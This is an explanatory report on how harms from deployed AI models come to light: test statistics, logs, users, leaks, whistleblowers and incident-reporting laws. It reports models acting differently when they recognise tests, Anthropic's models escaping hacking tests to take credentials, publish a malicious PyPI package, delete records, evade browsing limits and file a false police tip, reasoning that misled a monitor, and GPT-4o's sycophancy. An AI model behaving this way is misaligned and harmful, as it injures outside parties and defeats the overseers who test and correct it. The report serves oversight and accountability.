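Even a test on the right subject can miss a rare failure. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations and testers run n independent conversations. Each has a 1 − p chance of avoiding failure, so the chance that none of them contains a failure is (1 − p)^n.

If the testers see no failures, how large could p still be? The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining p satisfies

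(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain 300,000 failures. Testers would need about 3 million conversations without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

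Now suppose that the model really does fail once in a million conversations. The chance that 10,000 tests catch it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. The testers will almost certainly see nothing, yet a billion conversations would contain about 1,000 failures.

| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests catch at least one | Expected failures in a billion conversations |
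|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

These figures assume that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. If testers produce 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 questions, they may learn little more than they would from 100 tests, and the bound after 100 tests without a failure is 3%.

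Testers can also do better than the table shows by focusing on the kinds of conversation where failures are likely. If a failure that happens in one in a million conversations overall happens in one in a thousand of a particular kind, 10,000 tests of that kind should produce about ten examples. Expert attackers beat random sampling this way, but they have to know or guess which kind of conversation to try.

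### Long conversations and vulnerable users

Tests that use single messages can miss failures that appear in longer conversations. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of single messages that raised suicide or self-harm. It then ran longer conversations in which another Claude model played the user, following instructions written by policy experts. Mythos 5 behaved appropriately throughout only 54% of these conversations, and Fable 58%, each with a margin of error of 14 points. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, the figure was 70%.

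Part of the drop from 99.67% occurs because one unacceptable reply makes the whole conversation unacceptable. If each reply in a hypothetical 20-reply conversation had a 97% chance of being acceptable, only 54% of conversations would be acceptable throughout. At 99.67% per reply, about 94% would be. The rest of the drop must come from harder moments in the longer tests or from the model getting worse as a conversation goes on. The published scores don't separate these two explanations.

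Simulated users also vary only as much as the instructions written for them. Experts write those instructions to test for dangers they already know about, but a real person in distress may come back every night for months and say things no expert thought of.

Tests on ordinary users can hide harm to the few who are vulnerable, because the results are averaged across everyone. Suppose a company tests a new version on 10,000 people, ten of whom are vulnerable. If the version harms all ten and pleases most of the others, the trial will look like a success.

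### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so testers often track how often it mentions being tested. Mythos 5 did well by that measure. It never raised the possibility in AISI's unprompted sabotage test, and did so in 1.3% of cases in the test where sabotage had already begun.

AISI then directly asked Mythos 5 to tell real data from an artificial copy. It was right 84% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Opus 4.7, an earlier Claude model, scored 60%. A model that doesn't mention being tested may therefore still be able to recognize a test. AISI's new methods for making tests more realistic nearly eliminated mentions of being tested, but barely reduced the model's ability to tell the difference when asked.

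Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that the drop isn't clearly an improvement. The newer model may be less aware of tests, or its awareness may be harder to see.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. To measure this, Anthropic's researchers weakened three patterns inside Mythos 5 that they associated with awareness of being tested, then ran 200 test scenarios. When they weakened one, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects. Weakening unrelated patterns, as a control, also changed behaviour somewhat. The experiment suggests that ordinary test scores make the model look a little better than it is, but doesn't establish by how much.

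The bias can also make a model look worse in testing than it would in real use. Andon Labs, another outside tester, had Fable run a simulated vending-machine business. The model proposed fixing prices with its competitors. At one point it also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were simulated, so it might have treated a real customer better.

More realistic tests may not fully solve the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. Anthropic found that suspicious scenarios, such as a request to buy nuclear material, produced more signs of test awareness than innocuous ones, and some dangers are hard to test without an odd-looking scenario. Anthropic also has no reliable supply of real conversations with equally high stakes, so it can't check whether the model shows these signs as often in those.

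### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A test before release covers one version of a system, and companies keep changing their systems afterwards. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna under the same names. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the July versions stayed in use in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI reran its safety evaluations on the new versions, but a user's complaint about "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either the July or the August version.

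One such change, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

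The update had passed OpenAI's main checks. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that its offline evaluations, which it runs before giving a model to users, "generally looked good". OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users while the rest kept the old one, and the small group seemed to like it.

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag it. Some were worried about the model's tone and style, and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update had good test results, and OpenAI released it despite these concerns. ISPR's *Perils of presence* describes this as overriding the experts. That is fair, although the testers' concerns were much less specific than a warning that the model would support a delusion.

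Within days, users were widely reporting that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's message. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. By the next day it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users within hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about four days.

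The tests probably missed this failure because flattery scored well on them. The behaviour was common, so the rule of three doesn't explain the miss. OpenAI said that in training it had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. An A/B test that measures whether people like a new version has much the same bias, since many people enjoy flattery. Adding a million more users to the test would probably have made the result more precise without removing the bias.

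The flattery became public quickly because huge numbers of people saw it at once, found it ridiculous and could post examples. A person whose delusion the model had confirmed might have seen nothing to complain about. GPT-4o stayed in service after the rollback and later became the subject of lawsuits.

### Wider tests

Companies have added tests for harms they had missed. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user tried to draw out bad replies. OpenAI reports the share of the model's replies that complied with its policies.

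| Subject | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.5% | 82.0% | 99.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.5% | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. Sol did much better than GPT-5.5 on mental health, but a single overall score could hide that it did slightly worse on self-harm, where both were well behind GPT-5.4. OpenAI released Sol despite knowing this. The scores aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counts acceptable replies and Anthropic counts conversations that were acceptable throughout.

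The blogger Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, criticised the same kind of measure in the card for the previous model. It records whether the model broke OpenAI's policy, but whether the reply helped or harmed the user matters more. A reply could follow the policy fully and still leave a desperate person feeling worse.

Because of the results of its longer tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic rewrote the system prompt for its own Claude app before launch. With the new prompt, Fable behaved appropriately in 96% of the simulated conversations, up from 58% without it. The fix was incomplete, because the new prompt did less to reduce Fable's tendency to validate self-harm as a way of coping. It also doesn't automatically protect people who use Fable through other companies' products. Anthropic encourages those companies to add similar safeguards, but a companion app built without them could perform closer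 to the 58% result.

These tests are also small. If the 14-point margin is a 95% interval, the test used only about 50 conversations. Even a perfect score on 50 conversations would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%.

Another method, used by OpenAI, can draw on far more conversations. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. An automated grader then checks the new replies for violations. Because the conversations are real, they contain little to indicate a test, and OpenAI saw very few signs that Sol recognized them as tests. Using this method, OpenAI predicted that about 0.02% of Sol's replies would break the rules on mental health, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5. At 0.02%, a billion replies would include about 200,000 violations.

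To check the method, OpenAI simulated conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with the model's real use. For disallowed content, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer kinds of violation. The method also can't show where a new model would lead a user over a long conversation, because an older model writes every reply except the last.

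## First notice after release: company logs, users, reporters and employees

Once a model is in use, its developer can study real conversations instead of simulating them, which usually puts the developer in the best position to notice a harm first. But the public more often hears of the harm from someone else, such as a user, a relative, a reporter or an employee.

### What the developer can see

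Large developers can't have people read every conversation, so monitoring starts with classifiers, which score messages as they arrive. If a score passes a threshold, the system can block the reply, switch the user to a more cautious model or send the conversation to a human reviewer. The reviewer may ban the account or, rarely, call the police. OpenAI described a process like this in August 2025 for users who threaten other people. It said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

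The company has to set the threshold for human review high enough that reviewers are not overwhelmed by fiction, jokes and song lyrics, but low enough that they still see dangerous cases. Once it bans an account, it can no longer see what that person does, and they can open another account or go to a competitor.

A developer that learns of a new kind of failure can also search old logs to check whether it has happened before, which live monitoring can't do. But some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no logs, and a developer that publishes a model's weights has none from the copies other people run.

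Even a complete log records only the conversation, so it looks the same whether a user who stops writing has recovered, lost interest or died.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI used this kind of monitoring to estimate that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. It published the estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025.

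OpenAI gave no user total in the post. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts it at more than 800 million a week, which gives:

0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent

Some people are in both groups, so adding the two would count them twice. Multiplying by 52 to get a yearly figure would also be wrong, since many of the same people presumably return week after week.

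To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a worrying conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often real conversations matched them. The difficulty is that the conversations are so rare. A detector that wrongly flags a tiny fraction of ordinary users can still produce a large number of false alarms, because there are so many ordinary users:

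measured share = (true share × fraction of true cases caught) + (share of everyone else × false alarm rate)

Suppose that 0.1% of users are at risk, and that the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else (these figures are invented). The measured share is then about 0.08% + 0.05% = 0.13%, and nearly four in ten flagged users are false alarms. If the false alarm rate doubles to 0.1%, the measured share rises to about 0.18%. With 800 million users, that means 400,000 more people are flagged even though the number at risk hasn't changed.

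OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change significantly. It doesn't give the detector's error rates, so readers can't correct the estimates for those errors. The true numbers could be well above or below 560,000 and 1.2 million.

They are also counts of people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT. Estimating the harm would require knowing how often the model answered them badly, and OpenAI published only relative changes in that rate. For example, it estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. A 65% cut could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The test scores in the same post don't show which is closer, because OpenAI chose hard conversations for the test. Its clinicians agreed on whether a reply was bad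 71% to 77% of the time.

Only OpenAI could have produced even rough versions of these numbers, because they require a representative sample of users' private conversations. Researchers could ask volunteers to donate their chats, but at a rate of 0.07%, a sample of 10,000 typical users would include only about seven people with signs of psychosis or mania. People in the middle of a psychotic episode are also unlikely to sign up for a study.

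OpenAI published the estimates, which it called an initial analysis, almost three years after it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It didn't say when it had first noticed the problem. It announced at the same time that its model had improved, and unfavorable figures are easiest for a company to release when it can also report progress.

### Anthropic's searches of its own tests

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a series of cases in which its models had acted on real outside systems during the company's tests or internal use. The cases are relevant here because outsiders bore the consequences and because Anthropic had the records for weeks or months before anyone examined them properly.

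Anthropic started reviewing its own hacking tests two days after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by 24 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

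In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The tests had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built them, although the instructions stated that there was none.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took credentials from it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, including one belonging to a security company, whose credentials the model then used.

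Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In the PyPI case, automatic defences detected and removed the package, but nobody at PyPI could have known that an AI model in a misconfigured test had written it, because only Anthropic's transcripts showed this.

The July search was incomplete because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. They recorded a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

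Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the search had found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Because one of the company's own models was judging the others, it could have missed the same problems they did. Finding all four known incidents again is some reassurance, though four is a small number to test a search on.

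In September Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had left out.

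Anyone who read only the July post would therefore have had a more favorable view of the models than Anthropic held six weeks later. This is partly because Anthropic published within a week. Publishing that early and correcting the account afterwards still seems better than saying nothing until September, because the affected companies could start repairs in July. But outsiders couldn't have made the correction themselves, because Anthropic had released little of the underlying material.

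Live monitoring might have caught the incidents sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a new classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new live blocking monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. Another new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation was persuasive enough to mislead the monitor.

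### The false murder tip

On 18 July, while Anthropic's hacking tests were still running, a smaller model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of them was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. The model filled in the form for a real unsolved killing and wrote "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

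The site's records show the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Although the police had the tip, they had no reason to suspect that an AI had written it. Anthropic hadn't noticed what was in the transcript it held.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes officials criticising the company for taking two months to report the incident. Anthropic seems to have been unaware of the tip for most of that time. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, Anthropic knew for at most about 19 of the 81 days before it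 told the police. Whether the delay was in detection or reporting may not matter much to a police force, since a false lead left uncorrected for eleven weeks wastes the same amount of work.

The public learned of the tip on 9 October, when Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the behaviour the company had found into four kinds. Models had submitted sensitive forms, run commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on their browsing. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House, but it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in their own statement.

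| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Intrusions by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | More than two months later | 9 October |

In all three rows, Anthropic took longer to find the event than to publish it. A rival's disclosure prompted one of the first two finds, and METR's request for transcripts prompted the other. No law on ordinary customer use requires a developer to search this thoroughly, and searching customers' conversations would conflict with privacy promises that don't cover test transcripts.

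### Users and families

Unlike the developer, users know what happened after the conversation. They also have a copy of it. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, users' screenshots established the problem within days.

A relative who suspects a chatbot has a harder job, because the chats are on someone else's phone, behind a password. In August 2025 Reuters reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who was cognitively impaired after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. That March, he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later. His family found the messages and gave them to Reuters.

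Almost five months passed between his death and the article. Meta declined to comment on the death, so it is unclear when the company first knew about it. Without the messages, the public record would have shown only that an old man fell in a car park. Other families have found similar chats and gone to court over them.

Saved chats are strong evidence of what the model wrote, but weaker evidence of how common the behaviour is or whether the company had chosen to allow it. In this case, Reuters could determine whether Meta had chosen to allow the behaviour because it also had an internal Meta document.

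### Leaked documents and press inquiries

The document was more than 200 pages of internal standards for what Meta's chatbots could say. Its examples of acceptable behaviour included engaging a child "in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. The company confirmed the document was genuine, called the examples mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

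Meta's internal standards document showed that people had written and approved a rule allowing its chatbots to flirt with children. Outside tests could have shown that a chatbot sometimes did this, but Meta could then have called it a malfunction, and outsiders would have struggled to prove otherwise. The public learned of the rule on 14 August 2025, though staff who worked with the standards had known about it since it was written. Meta changed the rule within days or weeks of a reporter's questions and could have done so earlier.

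In the next case, the company's monitoring had at least partly worked. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at the family home and then six people at a school. Ten days later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about the attacker's ChatGPT account since June 2025. Automated review had flagged descriptions of gun violence, and about a dozen employees discussed the account. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but OpenAI banned the account without contacting them.

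OpenAI said the conversations had not met its standard for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the shooting. The company later disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, and that it would have referred the first account under its revised criteria.

So people inside OpenAI knew about the account about eight months before the massacre, and the public learned that it had been flagged ten days after. There is a reasonable argument for the stricter standard, since many people write violent fiction or vent to a chatbot, and a company that reported them all would send the police to many harmless people's doors. But nobody outside OpenAI could weigh that argument against the risk without knowing how many accounts the company had flagged, how many it had referred or what happened next. The account may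 also have stood out less among all the others at the time than it does in hindsight.

It remains uncertain whether police could have prevented the attack or whether the chatbot influenced it. The reporting established only that employees had a debate, which the company had no duty to publish and which would probably have stayed private if nobody had talked.

### Researchers who report flaws

Outside researchers can look for flaws in a product that is already on sale and report them before anyone exploits them. In July 2026, for example, Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul had found a flaw in the protection that restricts which web addresses Anthropic's Claude chatbot may visit. The restriction is meant to stop a malicious page from tricking Claude into sending a user's private information to a stranger.

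Software security has had customs for reporting flaws for decades. The finder tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, and then publishes. Researchers followed this pattern in 2023 after discovering that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, eventually began outputting text from its training data, including people's contact details. They found the flaw in July, told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November.

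Many AI flaws don't fit these customs well. A company may have a reporting address for security bugs but none for a chatbot that gives worse medical advice to women. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so telling one company leaves the others exposed. Researchers may also break a company's terms of service just by looking for flaws, since these terms often forbid attempts to get past safeguards. The company can then close their accounts, and in the US they could also face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

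*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes remedies. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering far more than security bugs. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose model might have the same flaw.

A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules. A typical rule would forbid collecting other users' data, or publishing an attack before the company has had time to respond. An earlier proposal by Longpre and others also asked for protection against account suspensions, because a researcher who loses access can't continue even if no one sues.

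Someone who sold an attack or stole data would have broken the rules of engagement, so a criminal caught by the company could not excuse it as research. A company could more reasonably object to the work of handling reports. Developers would receive many complaints about single odd answers, and even a good report may describe a tendency that no one knows how to remove. Staff would still have to sort the reports, though a standard form helps.

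A company's promise also can't bind a prosecutor. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security research under the hacking law, which lowers the risk of prosecution. It is less clear whether testing a chatbot for discrimination or for its effect on a depressed user counts as security research. Government testers mostly leave out those subjects before release, so the legal uncertainty affects the outside testing that would add most.

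### Employees and California's SB 53

Employees can see things no outside test would uncover, such as an ignored warning or a rule that someone approved, but they can lose their jobs for telling anyone. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models in force since January 2026, therefore bars their developers from retaliating against certain employees who report certain dangers. It also voids contracts that would keep those employees silent.

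The law covers employees whose work is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with a biological weapon.

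The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and bring reports to their officers and directors every quarter. If a punished employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

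Critics consider SB 53's whistleblower protections too narrow. They don't cover a sales engineer who stumbles on evidence of a dangerous capability, or a contractor who reviews flagged conversations. A safety employee might also learn that a chatbot has encouraged three users to kill themselves, but three deaths in separate conversations fall far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. Unless the company has also broken SB 53's other rules, the employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers far more workers, but it protects reports of suspected legal violations, and encouraging an unhealthy dependence on a chatbot may not clearly violate any law.

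SB 53's protections are limited because the legislature wrote the law about catastrophes and developers worry that broad protection would shield people who leak trade secrets. The list of permitted recipients reflects that worry. It excludes reporters and outside safety organisations, and the law would not have protected the Meta leak.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave the company's first explanation, which was that an internal investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information. Reports added that some of the information might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

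According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied mishandling anything and wrote that the company's statements about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to work and speak in ways that had been normal until the week before.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said on 9 October that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had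 been working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor advanced models, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Both accounts could be true, since the researchers could have broken a written policy while doing what they sincerely believed was their work, particularly if the policy was unclear about what an invited investigator could see. Deciding between the accounts would require the policy, the messages and the findings of OpenAI's investigation, none of which is public. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold confidential material, but it has not offered a summary specific enough to check.

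SB 53 might not have helped the three dismissed researchers even if their account is right. As safety researchers they may well be covered employees, but the law does not list outside evaluators as recipients of reports. Nobody has said publicly that their messages concerned a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, either. METR had published its findings on the breach in late August, about a month before the dismissals became known. METR's next investigation at OpenAI will depend on employees who have read about the dismissals.

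## Legal duties to report incidents

SB 53, the California law that protects some safety employees who report dangers, also requires their employers to report certain events to the state. New York and Illinois have passed laws based on the same definition, and both take effect in January 2027. The European Union's rules cover many more kinds of harm, but a large part of them does not yet apply to anything because of a postponement.

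### California's SB 53

SB 53 places the reporting duty on frontier developers, those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Companies that only deploy other developers' models have no duty under the law. If a firm builds a companion app on another company's model and learns that a user has died, SB 53 doesn't require it to tell anyone.

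A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Weights: someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- Loss of control: a frontier model gets out of control and causes death or bodily injury.
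- Deception: a model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is the same as in the law's whistleblower rules: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

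The developer must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the local police, within 24 hours.

A report under SB 53 has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to supply logs, explain the cause or estimate how many people the event affected. It may amend the report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. For example, Anthropic substantially changed its account of its models' intrusions between July and September 2026. A company that had filed the equivalent of the July account under SB 53 would have had no express duty to send the state the September one. The law does forbid materially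 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Few people see the reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review those from developers and may review those from members of the public, who can file them confidentially through the same online portal. The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them by request.

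From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report containing anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Only a few companies train models this large, so a detailed summary could easily reveal which company was involved. A summary vague enough to avoid this may give the public little more than the number of incidents.

So far the public doesn't know how many reports have been filed. The portal's page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains what people can file but gives no count. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A total of zero in the first annual report wouldn't show whether developers are complying,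 because it could mean either that no incident met the definition or that a developer didn't report one that did.

Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and the summaries are confidential too. They could give the state some warning about a model the public can't yet use, but only about risks the company decided to assess.

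### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both states use California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. The version New York first passed was broader, and could count a serious failure of a developer's controls as an incident even if nobody was hurt, provided it gave evidence of increased risk. The final version repealed that text.

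Illinois and New York both give developers less time to report than California does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York's law also sets a 72-hour limit, which can start at that point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

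California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to dispute the deadline. Suppose that on 1 March a developer sees strong signs that it has lost control of a model and that someone has been injured, and that its investigation confirms this on 20 March. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due on 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March and had until 4 April to report it.

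New York's reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's reports go to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, so the official who can sue the developer learns of the incident at once. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires annual summaries from 2028, and Illinois requires its first by January 2029.

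A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million in any of the three states. New York and Illinois raise the maximum to $3 million for later violations. The penalty clauses name only large frontier developers, although the reporting duty also covers smaller ones. A start-up with little revenue that had used investors' money to train a frontier model would have to report an incident, but would face no penalty under these clauses for failing to do so.

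Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks how well the company follows its safety framework, the published document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an audit could reveal that the company's procedures would miss such an incident. The company must publish the auditor's report with redactions.

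### The European Union

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. The first, in Article 73, applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and some safety components of regulated products. They must report any serious incident, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies, and unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could also qualify.

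The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally do so at the latest 15 days after it or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. This limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law. If the provider is short of time, it may file an incomplete report first.

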